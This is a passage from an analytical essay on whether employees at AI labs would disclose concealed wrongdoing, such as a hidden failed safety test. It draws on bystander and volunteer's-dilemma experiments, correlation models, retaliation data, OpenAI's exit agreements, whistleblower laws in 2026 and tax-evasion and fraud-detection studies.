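*Application*, a chapter that re-estimates their model, gives enough detail to calculate the gap. The cost of volunteering was a quarter of the benefit, so the theory predicts at least one volunteer in 94% of pairs and 78% of groups of 12. In the fitted model, 67% of people volunteer in pairs and 20% in groups of 12, so 89% of pairs and 93% of groups of 12 would have a volunteer. This model assumes that people choose somewhat erratically. A few volunteer when, according to the theory, they shouldn't, and a large group has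 more such people.

Much larger groups gave a similar result. In *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018), 648 people played once. Each person gained €10 if anyone in their group volunteered, and volunteering cost either €5 or €8. Among groups of three, 67% had a volunteer when it cost €5 and 41% when it cost €8. All 16 groups with 15 or more members had at least one. In a group of 103 people where volunteering cost €5, about 22 volunteered, while the theory predicts an average of less than one. There was only one group of about 100 at each cost, so we shouldn't rely much on the exact rates.

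In a third experiment, team size had no detectable effect on whether individuals volunteered. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, hired more than 2,000 online workers to classify hate speech, then asked for a volunteer from each team to do a second batch, which would earn the whole team a bonus. Between 51% and 55% of workers volunteered in teams of 3, 30 and 300. Team size did matter when the researchers told workers that the extra batch served no purpose beyond the bonus. People may therefore be less inclined to leave a task to others when they think it's worth doing for its own sake. Someone who wants to stop the release of a dangerous model presumably thinks that about speaking up.

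Participants in these experiments gave up a few euros or a few minutes by acting, whereas an insider might lose a job and a fortune in shares. Such large losses don't necessarily make the volunteer's dilemma more applicable, though, because they may leave few people willing to act under any circumstances.

Campos-Mercade (2020), in *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, added such people to the game. If most people would act when alone, a group can do worse than a lone witness because its members leave it to each other to act. If few people would act when alone, a group does better, because it is more likely to include one of them, and that person can't count on anyone else. Eighty earlier studies of helping showed the same pattern. A group was more likely to help than a lone bystander in 48 of them and less likely in the other 32, and the two were about equally likely to help when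 roughly 80% of lone bystanders did.

Campos-Mercade applies the rule to whistleblowing, where it supports the headcount argument because all the estimates of p in the previous section are below 80%. Most of the estimates for disclosures outside the company are far below 80%.

For example, suppose that only one person in a hundred cares enough about the failed test to speak despite the personal harm, and that for these people the harm is half as large as the benefit of disclosure. If nine people know, any willing person among them will speak, and the chance of a disclosure is 8.6%. The chance rises to 50% when about 69 people know. Beyond that, willing people sometimes stay silent because they expect someone else to speak, and the chance stays close to 50% however large the group becomes. In this version of the game, free-riding limits the chance of a disclosure only once that chance is already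 fairly high.

Other experiments support the same conclusion. In *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?*, individuals gave less often when others could also give, but the recipients ended up better off. A later experiment by Campos-Mercade found that each person in a larger group was less likely to help and slower to do so, but the person in need got help sooner and more often. So p probably falls as more people know, but usually by too little to cancel out the larger K.

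### Taking silence for agreement

This changes when people can watch each other. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked each subject to say which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. Everyone else in the room was working for Asch, and on some rounds they all gave the same wrong answer aloud. Subjects agreed with them on about a third of those rounds, although people who answered alone almost never made a mistake. About a quarter of the subjects never did.

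In Asch's conformity experiments, a unanimous majority of three had about as much influence as a much larger one, so a tester may feel as much pressure from a small team as from a whole company. When one other person in the room gave the right answer, subjects went along with the majority only about a quarter as often, and a larger group is more likely to include such an ally. However, Asch's subjects were strangers judging the lengths of lines, and an ally may be less help to someone who is worried about being fired.

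In a second experiment in 1968, Latané and Darley tested the effect of other people's calm by letting smoke seep into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three students sat together, someone reported it in only three of eight groups, or 38%. If each of the three had decided independently and been as likely to report it as a student alone, someone would have reported it in 98% of groups. Unlike in the seizure experiment, a group of three was much less likely to act than one student alone.

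The students in the smoky room could see that nobody else looked worried. They seem to have fallen into pluralistic ignorance, which is especially common in emergencies where the signs are unclear, according to Lumen Learning's psychology course *Group Behavior*. Suppose the nine people who know about the failed test meet to discuss it, and an executive remarks that the threshold was always too strict. A tester who disagrees sees eight people taking notes and decides that few of them share the objection. All six testers could disagree with the executive while each believes they are in the minority.

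An outsider could easily mistake pluralistic ignorance for normalization of deviance, because nobody objects in either case. If the testers wrote down their opinions in private, those who had come to accept the lower standard would defend it, while those in pluralistic ignorance would say that the model should not have passed. Pluralistic ignorance should also be much easier to end, because once one tester objects openly, the others know they aren't alone.

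It's unclear how serious a disputed test result is, so people look to their colleagues to judge, as they would with smoke from a vent. A street fight is easier to recognize as serious, which is a reason to doubt that the high rate of intervention in the surveillance footage would carry over to a lab.

### The letter that nearly all of OpenAI signed

In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday. Staff responded with a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reported that around 500 employees signed initially. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that 747 out of 770, or 97%, had signed by the end of Monday. Mobile World Live noted that Ilya Sutskever, a member of the board that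 had fired Altman, reportedly signed too.

Such near unanimity doesn't prove that people copied each other, since many employees may simply have thought the board had made a terrible mistake. They also shared a financial reason to sign, because a sale of employee shares that valued the company at $86 billion was under way, according to Fortune (2023). The prospect of jobs at Microsoft made the threat to leave less risky. Once most people had signed, anyone who hadn't would have stood out if Altman came back.

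We can't tell how much each of these mattered, but the headcount argument has a problem in any case, because employees' decisions aren't independent if they imitate each other or face the same pressures. If a large share sale makes one employee reluctant to damage the company, it probably makes hundreds of others reluctant too.

The letter is little evidence of how often OpenAI's staff would disclose wrongdoing. Signing it put people on the side of a popular leader and nearly all their colleagues, whereas a person who discloses wrongdoing may have to oppose both. The signatures may also be a poor guide to what people wanted. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), relaying a Business Insider story, reports that staff did not want to work for Microsoft at all.

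### A thousand people who decide alike

An extreme case shows how much correlation can matter. Suppose that in one lab in a hundred, everyone who learns of serious wrongdoing will speak within a year, and that in the other 99 nobody will. The average chance that a person who knows will speak is 1%, and the chance of a disclosure at a lab picked at random is the same, whether one person knows or 5,000 do.

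The beta-binomial model covers the cases between this extreme and full independence. Each lab has its own p, which might depend on its culture, its pay, and how its leaders treated the last person who complained. People within a lab decide independently, all with that lab's p. Across labs, p follows a beta distribution, a curve over values between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The average p is α/(α + β).

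With α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, the average is again 1%. About two-thirds of labs have a p below one in a thousand, while about 6% have a p above 5%. The first person stays silent with probability 9.9/10, or 99%. If they do, the lab is slightly more likely to be a quiet one, so the second person stays silent with probability 10.9/11, or 99.1%. If the first 99 people all stay silent, the hundredth does too with probability 108.9/109, or 99.9%. Multiplying all one hundred probabilities gives the chance that everyone stays silent.

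The table compares this with independence and with a milder correlation (α = 1, β = 99). The average chance per person is 1% a year in every column.

| People who know | Independent | Mild correlation | Strong correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8.6% | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% | 22% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 91% | 37% |
| 5,000 | Over 99.9% | 98% | 47% |

Under strong correlation, if one person speaks, the chance that a given colleague also speaks is 10% instead of 1%. Under mild correlation, it is 2%. Even the strong correlation may not look very strong from inside a lab, but it makes the chance that at least one of 5,000 people speaks about the same as for 62 people who decide independently.

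Correlation barely matters when nine people know, because with a 1% chance each, disclosure was already unlikely. It lowers the chance of exposure most when so many people know that exposure looked certain. The chance still rises down every column, but under strong correlation it rises so slowly that reaching 90% would take more than 90 billion people. No real lab could be that large, and nobody has measured the correlation among people who know a lab's secrets. The figures only show how much the result depends on the simple formula's unstated assumption that people decide independently.

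Under the model, we should also think a disclosure less likely after a year without one. If 1,000 people know and the correlation is strong, the chance of a disclosure in the first year is 37%. If nobody speaks that year, the chance in the second year is 7%, because the silence suggests that people at this lab don't talk.

### When one disclosure brings others

Defenders of the headcount argument can reply that correlation leaves more labs with no disclosures but gives the other labs more of them. In all three columns, 1,000 people who know make an average of ten disclosures a year. With strong correlation, 63% of labs have none, so the others average about 27 each. A lab that can dismiss one former employee as bitter or confused would struggle to dismiss 27 that way.

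This matters most for small groups. Suppose outsiders will believe the story of the failed test only if at least two people tell it. If nine people know, the chance that at least two speak within a year is 0.3% if they decide independently and 1.8% if their decisions are strongly correlated. If 100 people know, independent decisions again give the higher chance, at 26% against 15%.

The beta-binomial model assumes that people at the same lab are alike, but not that they influence each other. If a first disclosure persuades others to speak, the headcount argument is stronger. Suppose each of the nine has a 1% chance of speaking first, and once somebody has spoken, each of the other eight has a 10% chance of following. The chance of a first disclosure is still 8.6%, but if it happens, there is a 57% chance that at least one more person comes forward.

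Whether such a cascade happens can depend on one person. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this in 1978 with a model in which each person joins in once a certain number of others have. Suppose one of the nine would speak regardless, a second would speak if one other person had, a third if two had, and so on. All nine end up speaking. But if the second person instead needs two others to speak first, only the first person speaks, although the two groups would look almost identical in a survey. A larger group is more likely to include both someone who will go first and someone who needs only one example.

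There is some evidence that people are more likely to speak up when their colleagues do. *Every voice has its bright and dark sides*, a study of how employees react when a colleague speaks up, found that observers tended to feel inspired and to speak up themselves. Hillenbrand and colleagues found that workers were more likely to volunteer if they expected a teammate to do so, the reverse of what the volunteer's dilemma predicts. But neither study involved reporting serious wrongdoing, which takes much more courage than following a colleague who has made a suggestion at a meeting.

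A cascade can also increase K, because one disclosure can give people who each knew only part of what happened the information they were missing. For example, a tester who believed the executives' story about a retest may read a colleague's account in a newspaper and realise that there was no second test.

But colleagues can follow an example only if they know about it. A newspaper story reaches everyone at the lab, while a confidential report to a hotline or a regulator may reach no colleagues, which is one reason some people favour tools that pool reports. Confidentiality also preserves diffusion of responsibility, since each of the nine can go on assuming that somebody else has already filed a report. The punishment is often easier to see than the disclosure, because the other eight will notice if the person who filed the report loses their job a month later.

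## Retaliation and the legal cost of speaking

A tester deciding whether to report the failed weapons test has to weigh a personal loss against a benefit that would go mostly to strangers. In the volunteer's dilemma, that loss was a single number, c. In practice it has several parts, and a lab's growth affects some much more than others.

As before, b is the value the tester places on exposing the result and q is the chance that a report leads to exposure. Let i be the chance that the lab works out who made the report, r the chance that it then retaliates, and L the loss if it does, after any compensation. A tester who weighs only these things will speak if

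q × b > i × r × L

Suppose a tester could lose $2 million, and the lab has a 50% chance of identifying them and a 60% chance of retaliating if it does. The expected cost of reporting is $600,000. If one report in ten leads to exposure, the tester would have to value exposure at about $6 million to justify reporting. An anonymous channel that cut the chance of identification to 5% would lower that threshold to $600,000. Doubling the chance that a report leads to exposure would help as much as halving the expected cost, which fits the finding that federal employees cared more about whether their agency would act than about the consequences for themselves.

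Hardly anyone does this calculation before speaking, and many who speak seem to do so because they think it is right. The formula is still useful for working out whether a given change raises or lowers p.

### What changes as a lab grows

A whistleblower can be anonymous only among the people who know about the wrongdoing. If that number, K, stays at nine, a whistleblower at a larger lab is no harder to identify. A larger lab can also better afford a security team to look for whoever talked.

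The money an employee risks by reporting depends more on the lab's value than on its headcount, though the two tend to rise together. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites self-reported pay data in which the median engineer at Anthropic makes about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity. Employees earn their shares gradually and can sell them only at certain times, so they may have several years' salary tied up in the company they would be reporting. If the company's value triples, so does this part of L. However, later recruits usually get smaller stakes, so a large lab may also have many employees with less to lose. A stock market listing should also reduce the amount at risk, because staff can then sell the shares they have already earned.

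A rich lab can also afford to fight a former employee in court for years, and losing would hurt it less. Gitau and colleagues point out that a payout of $600,000 would hardly matter to a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation.

A whistleblower's chance of finding another job depends more on the industry than on the lab. Beri and Baker describe AI as relatively tight-knit and expect whistleblowers to face serious social consequences. If a few big labs employ most of the researchers in a specialty, one hostile reference could shut a whistleblower out of much of the field. But someone leaving a large lab has more former colleagues elsewhere who might vouch for them.

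Foreign staff face a further risk at a lab of any size. Many work on visas such as the H-1B, which depend on an employer's sponsorship, so they can lose the right to stay in the country if they lose their job.

Together, these effects could lower p as a lab grows. In the earlier example, where one in a hundred of the other employees found out, tenfold growth raised K from about 25 to about 70. If the same growth made each of those people 64% less likely to speak, the chance of a disclosure would not rise. Nobody has measured whether p falls by anywhere near that much.

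### How often employers retaliate

Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, a non-profit that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Beri and Baker spent 90 to 180 minutes on a typical case, relying on interviews and reputable press reports. Where the sources were unclear, they gave a range, counting every unclear case as a no for the low end and as a yes for the high end.

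| What happened to the whistleblower | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Any retaliation | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Harm to career | 43–57% |
| Little or no effect on career | 23–40% |
| Benefit to career | 17–30% |

At least 13 of the 30 feared retaliation before they spoke, and at least 12 doubted that anyone would act. At least 26 seem to have had a moral motive. At least 10 also seem to have held a grudge, which an employer's lawyers would certainly bring up, though a grudge doesn't make a report false. Half made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83% had gone outside it by their last.

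Only four (13%) sought anonymity. All four got it at first, and two later lost it, including Chelsea Manning, who leaked to WikiLeaks.

The sample includes only people whose reports succeeded and who became well known. That almost certainly makes the anonymity figure too low, as Beri and Baker acknowledge, because a named person makes a better news story. More recent cases from technology companies look very different. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders and campaigns for their protection, found 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders at AI and other technology companies raised concerns anonymously through journalists.

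The effect on the retaliation figure is harder to judge. The sample leaves out people whose reports failed, who may have fared worse because their employers won. It also leaves out people whose managers thanked them and fixed the problem, because journalists rarely write about such cases.

Surveys of ordinary employees give widely varying rates of retaliation. In the Merit Systems Protection Board's 2010 survey, about a third of the federal employees who thought they had been identified as the source of a report said they had suffered reprisals or threats. In the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's surveys, the share of Americans who said they suffered retaliation after reporting misconduct was 44% in 2017 and 79% in 2020. Retaliation is unlikely to have nearly doubled in three years. Much depends on what people count as retaliation, since far more of them will have been treated coldly by a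 manager than dismissed.

The federal figure of a third and Beri and Baker's 57% to 67% could both be right. Suppose a third of all whistleblowers suffer retaliation, and that those who do are three times as likely to become well known as those who don't. Retaliation would then appear in 60% of the well-known cases. That ratio is plausible because punishing someone for an internal complaint gives them a reason to go to a newspaper and gives the newspaper a better story.

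But the federal survey probably understates the risk for a lab insider. It went only to current employees, so it missed anyone who had lost their job for speaking, and most of the wrongdoing it covered was waste. An insider who accuses named executives of hiding a weapons test threatens them far more than one who complains about a badly managed contract. Around half is a reasonable guess for the first insider's chance of retaliation, but it is only a guess.

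Winning in court may not undo the harm from retaliation. AIWI describes Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety concerns at Tesla and brought two legal cases after the company put him under surveillance and sanctioned him. He won both and received about £10,000, but he is still unemployed. However, three of the six named whistleblowers in AIWI's collection went on to found organisations that work to hold AI companies to account.

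### OpenAI's exit agreements

A lab can also use contracts to deter staff from speaking out, even before they have anything to disclose. OpenAI did this with its non-disparagement agreements for departing staff, which came to light in May 2024. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) reports that the terms would have barred former staff from criticising the company indefinitely, even using facts that were already public. Anyone who refused to sign stood to lose vested equity (shares they had already earned).

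Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who was leaving the company, refused to sign. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), he was risking nearly $2 million, which AIWI puts at 85% of his family's net worth. The company knew who hadn't signed, so he couldn't hope to go unidentified, as an ordinary whistleblower can. He was taking this risk only to keep the right to speak later.

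After the press coverage, OpenAI promised not to enforce the terms. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Seven of them, including Kokotajlo, gave their names, and six signed anonymously. The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns and that ordinary whistleblower protection was little use, because it focuses on illegal acts and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to drop non-disparagement terms, to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who go public after other routes have failed.

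Lawyers for some of them also wrote to the SEC that the agreements broke its rules, which forbid contracts that stop people from reporting securities violations to the agency. Senator Chuck Grassley, who later introduced the main federal bill on AI whistleblowers, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive about the agreements.

This episode counts against the headcount argument. A post on the forum LessWrong, which AIWI cites, estimated that the agreements had already bound more than 500 former employees. If that is right, hundreds of people had read the terms, but the public learned of them only around the time one person gave up the money. Some who signed may have seen the agreement as normal paperwork, and it also deterred them from discussing it. A defender of the argument can reply that when more employees leave a company, it is more likely that one will refuse the terms.

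OpenAI's promise did not change the law that had allowed it to propose the terms. Even a contract that a court would refuse to enforce can keep people quiet, because few want to pay for a lawsuit to find out.

### The law in late 2026

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies, so protection depends on the state, the industry and the type of wrongdoing. LawAI considers section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code the most important existing statute for frontier labs. It forbids employers from retaliating against staff who report a violation of any law or regulation, either to the government or within the company.

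An employer can usually offer another reason for a dismissal, as OpenAI did when it fired a safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. California's SB 497 makes that defence harder by treating punishment within 90 days of a protected report as retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and adds protection for people who report certain dangers even when no law has been broken. The statute, as published by FindLaw, lets a covered employee report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the lab's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a "catastrophic risk", or that the lab has violated the rest of SB 53. The lab may not retaliate against employees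 for such reports or use a contract to prevent them. It must also tell staff about their rights and give them an anonymous internal reporting channel, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

Both key definitions are narrow. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. The list includes expert-level help with a biological weapon, so the failed test would qualify. A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, a definition that Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls unprecedented.

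SB 53 also forbids labs from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The executives in the running example probably broke California law by announcing that the model passed. Section 1102.5 then protects any employee in the state who reports the lie to the government or a manager, whatever their job. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* makes the same point about SB 53 violations in general.

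If the executives instead release the model and say nothing about the test, they may have done nothing illegal. The six testers can still rely on SB 53, because assessing such risks is their job. An engineer who came across the result in shared code, or a press officer who heard about it at lunch, probably can't. Secrets spread through people like these as a lab grows, so the extra people who know in a large lab may have the least protection.

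New York almost adopted similar rules. The original version of its frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, had a section protecting employees, contractors and others, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), but the final version leaves it out. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York's general labour law still protects employees in any industry who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, so an engineer in a lab's New York office could have better protection than a colleague in San Francisco.

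The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees. It will mainly help people who work in the EU, and few of the people who would know about a hidden test at an American lab work there.

Six senators, three from each party, introduced a broader bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), on 15 May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Workers could not sign these rights away. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August that this gave the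 proposal its best chance of a vote.

A rival House draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own section on whistleblowers but might cancel state laws on frontier AI, including California's, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September.

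| Law | Status | Covers dangers that break no law? | Covers going to the press? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | In force | No | No |
| California SB 53 | In force | Catastrophic risks only, for some safety staff | No |
| New York's general labour law | In force | Yes | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | In force for the AI Act since August 2026 | Mostly no | Under strict conditions |
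| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Still a bill in August 2026 | Yes, with a catch | No |

However, the federal bill protects reports about a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, a phrase Gitau and colleagues want Congress to remove. An employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate. The executives in the example could point to the supposed retest as their response, and a court might take years to decide whether it was adequate.

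A sacked employee could also win their case and still lose money. The bill offers reinstatement and double back pay, but courts have not settled whether back pay includes shares that the employee had yet to earn. If it doesn't, an engineer with half their pay in equity would get twice their salary, which only equals what they would have made that year in the job. They would also miss out on any rise in the value of the lost shares. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention equity explicitly and to treat the withdrawal of a visa petition as retaliation.

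Experience with older laws suggests that such details matter. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report shareholder fraud. Grassley and Senator Patrick Leahy, who wrote that protection, later complained that the Labor Department's narrow readings of it had led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases. Many failed because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Outside evaluators could have the same problem under the AI bill. A researcher at an organisation such as METR might discover that a lab had misreported a test, but the researcher works for METR, not the lab.

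Sarbanes-Oxley would cover Anthropic's staff once the company's shares are publicly traded. A false claim about a safety test might count as shareholder fraud if it misled investors, so going public could make it safer for a growing lab's staff to report this kind of lie.

### Dangers that break no law

The most important gap in current American law is that an employee can see a grave danger but be unable to name a law that anyone has broken. SB 53 narrowed this gap in California but left much of it open. LawAI, discussing an early draft, gave the example of a model that provides extremely effective guidance on conventional explosives and terrorist attacks. This example still seems to fall outside the final law's list, even if the lab lies about the test.

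Since 2016, federal law has given immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A tester who reports a legal but dangerous release can't count on this immunity, and the lab could argue that the test result was a trade secret.

Lawmakers can't easily solve this by banning everything dangerous in advance, because technology changes faster than they can legislate. Bullock and Arnold compare AI with online file sharing. When Napster launched in 1999, its legality was unclear, and the Supreme Court did not settle the status of its successors until 2005.

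The case for closing this gap is strong. Companies might reasonably worry that protecting reports of lawful dangers would let any employee claim legal protection over a vague fear or a lost argument, but the words "substantial and specific" are meant to prevent that. Bullock and Arnold expect them to exclude highly speculative future harms, and courts have applied the same words to federal employees for decades. Since the report would go to an official or a manager, a mistaken one would take up some of the company's time but reveal nothing to its rivals.

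### Telling the press or a private group

None of the American laws in the table protects an employee who takes confidential information to a journalist or a private safety organisation. They therefore did not protect the three researchers whom OpenAI fired in 2026 for allegedly sharing information with such an organisation.

There are good reasons for the law not to protect every disclosure. LawAI warns that if it protected all disclosures about frontier models, a company could steal a rival's secrets just by hiring one of its employees. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or hostile governments reproduce it. A government office can store such material securely and check it before acting, whereas a private group, which anyone can start, may be careless or have links to a competitor.

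Employees can also be wrong. A tester may not know that a genuine retest took place. If the tester goes to a regulator, the lab can settle the matter by producing the second result, but a false newspaper story may do lasting damage. Bullock and Arnold saw no substantial industry pushback against the federal bill in 2025, but a right to brief the press might well have provoked some.

The weakness of this case is that it relies on officials to act. The SEC received six substantive complaints about Madoff's business and still failed to stop him. Officials may also be involved in the conduct an insider objects to. One of AIWI's anonymous cases concerns the Pentagon's request that Anthropic remove restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance from a contract. An insider who objected to that would have had little reason to report it to the federal government. All 16 of AIWI's anonymous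 cases reached the public through journalists.

Gitau and colleagues propose a compromise. The law would protect someone who goes public if they had already reported the matter and nobody took adequate action within a reasonable time, if they reasonably believed that the danger was imminent and serious, or if they reasonably believed that using official channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence. It would never protect the release of classified information. The EU directive already allows public disclosure on similar terms.

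The first two conditions would preserve most of what the companies can fairly ask for, particularly if the law protected disclosing that a model had failed a test but not disclosing the details of how it helped. The last condition is riskier because most people who distrust their employer can find some reason to think a complaint would be futile. A court would decide only afterwards whether that belief was reasonable, so an employee would still have to choose whether to call a journalist without knowing how the court would rule.

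## Whether larger organisations are exposed more often

When an organisation grows, more people can know about wrongdoing, but each of them can become less willing to report it. We can't tell from arithmetic alone which effect is larger. Comparing large and small organisations should help, but people often mix up different questions when they do this.

Large organisations almost certainly have more scandals in total, because they have more people who might do wrong. If every 50 employees produced one serious wrong a decade, and a tenth of those came to light whatever the size of the employer, a company of 5,000 would have ten scandals a decade and a company of 50 would have one a century. The larger company would seem worse at keeping secrets, although any given wrong would be just as likely to stay hidden there.

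The headcount argument is about whether a given wrong, such as hiding the failed weapons test, is more likely to come out in a larger organisation. That could be true even if each employee there is *less* likely to report it. Suppose nine people at a small lab know about the test, and each has a 0.1% chance of disclosing it in a given year. At a large lab 90 people know, but each is half as likely to disclose it. The chance that someone discloses it that year is 0.9% at the small lab and 4.4% at the large one. A survey would find the large lab's staff less willing to report wrongdoing, even though the test is more likely to come out there.

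### Why large firms may not cheat on tax

The strongest case for the claim comes from the economics of tax. In *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?*, Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2015) try to explain why tax evasion is so rare in rich countries, where audits are infrequent and fines are low. They cite US figures showing that people evade tax on 56% of personal income when others report little or no information about it to the government, but on less than 5% when employers, banks and others report most of it. Their explanation is that an employer with many staff can't safely lie.

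In their model, a firm and its N employees each report wages to the government, which investigates if the reports differ. They could agree to report lower wages and share the tax they save. If everyone could promise never to tell, they would report no wages and pay no tax. But a complex firm needs accurate records to run its business, and many employees use them. The model assumes that everyone at the firm knows about the fraud, that any one of them can prove it by revealing the records, and that the government never discovers it otherwise.

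Each employee has a small chance, ε, of giving the fraud away, perhaps after a quarrel, from conscience or by mistake. These chances are independent, so the chance that somebody does so is 1 − (1 − ε)^N, the same formula as in the headcount argument. A firm that gets caught has to pay the missing tax plus a fine of θ times that amount. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once

(1 + θ) × (1 − (1 − ε)^N) ≥ 1

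If the fine equals the unpaid tax, the chance of exposure has to reach 50% to deter evasion. With ε at one in a thousand, a firm needs 693 employees to reach that chance. If the fine is half as large, deterrence requires 1,099 employees. At the rate Grimes preferred, about 4 in a million, even the larger fine would deter only firms with roughly 170,000 employees or more.

Above the threshold, firms in the model don't cheat at all, so there is nothing to expose. Size therefore prevents wrongdoing in the model, whereas the usual headcount argument is only that size helps reveal it. Executives at a large lab might likewise decide against lying about a test because too many people would know. If so, a shortage of scandals at large labs could mean that their size was deterring wrongdoing. But this would happen only if the executives believed that exposure was likely, and if the penalty was large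 compared with what they gained from the release.

In a second version of the model, employees expose evasion for a reward rather than by accident. The government pays an informer a share, δ, of everything it recovers. Informers also have to pay their own missing tax and fine, so informing is worthwhile only for someone whose share of the total evasion is below δ. In a firm with more than 1/δ employees, at least one person's share must be below δ, so the agreement collapses. The United States pays 15% to 30% in large tax cases. Even at 15%, the model implies that seven people couldn't keep the secret. Kleven and colleagues accept that this is too optimistic, because a real informer may lose a job and fall out with coworkers. The reward has to cover those losses too, which may take a much larger firm.

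### When only a few people need to know

That result depends mostly on the assumption that everyone in the firm knows about the fraud. Kleven and colleagues also consider a case in which employees know about it only if the firm is under-reporting their own wages. The firm then cheats only on the wages of a few of its best-paid employees, and their number stays below a fixed limit however large the firm becomes. They note that much corporate tax evasion in practice uses shelters that only a few key accountants understand, and that firms planning to evade tax have "an incentive to limit the flow of information within the firm."

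This still helps a tax authority, because hiding more wages means letting more people in on the fraud, so a large firm can hide only a tiny share of its payroll. A lab that hides a failed test doesn't face this limit. Nine people can keep secret a result that affects the company's main product, and the gain from hiding it doesn't depend on how many others work there. The model therefore supports the headcount argument if more people know the secret as a lab grows, but gives it little support if K stays at nine.

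Wage fraud also requires each employee involved to send the government a false report, whereas the testers need only do nothing.

### Evidence from tax audits

The most direct evidence in the paper comes from Denmark, whose tax agency audited 1,650 randomly chosen firms in 2007. Evasion was 4.7% of revenue at firms with no employees and fell steeply as the number of employees rose. But the largest size band was 21 or more employees, so the audits can't show whether a secret is easier to keep among 50 people than among 5,000.

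The paper also compares 59 countries and finds that governments tend to collect more tax where more of the workforce is in firms with at least ten employees. In 14 rich countries, taxes rose from typically less than 10% of national income about a century ago to between 35% and 50% by the late twentieth century. Nearly all the growth came from taxes that rely on information from employers and other firms.

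This evidence fits the theory, but it doesn't show that fear of employees talking was the cause. Larger firms may pay more tax because they keep better records, borrow from banks that want to see honest accounts, or trade with businesses that report the same sales. Kleven and colleagues discuss these alternatives, and in an appendix they produce the same historical pattern from a model without whistleblowers, in which growing firms keep proper books because doing without them becomes too expensive.

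### How organisations discover fraud

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly surveys its members about frauds they have investigated. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so employee tips uncovered about 24% of all the cases. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it.

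These figures suggest that employees are good at catching fraud, but most of the cases involved people stealing from their own employer, which managers usually want to hear about. The figures also measure detection rather than public exposure. After discovering a fraud, organisations alerted the media in only 1% of cases. Frauds by owners, which are closer to a case where the lab's executives are hiding the test, took the longest to detect.

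Earlier editions compared organisations by size. In the 2018 edition, tips uncovered 44% of frauds at larger businesses and 29% at those with fewer than 100 employees, according to the Journal of Accountancy (2018). The Journal of Accountancy also reported a similar gap in the 2014 edition, 45% against 34%.

The percentages describe how known frauds were discovered, so they don't show whether a fraud is more likely to be exposed at a larger organisation. Suppose 100 frauds occur at large organisations and 100 at small ones, and tips uncover 20 in each group. If other methods uncover 25 more at the large organisations and 49 more at the small ones, tips account for 44% of the known frauds at large organisations and 29% at small ones, the same percentages as in 2018. In this example, a tip is equally likely to expose a fraud in either group, but 69 of the 100 frauds at small organisations are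 discovered, compared with 45 of the 100 at large ones.

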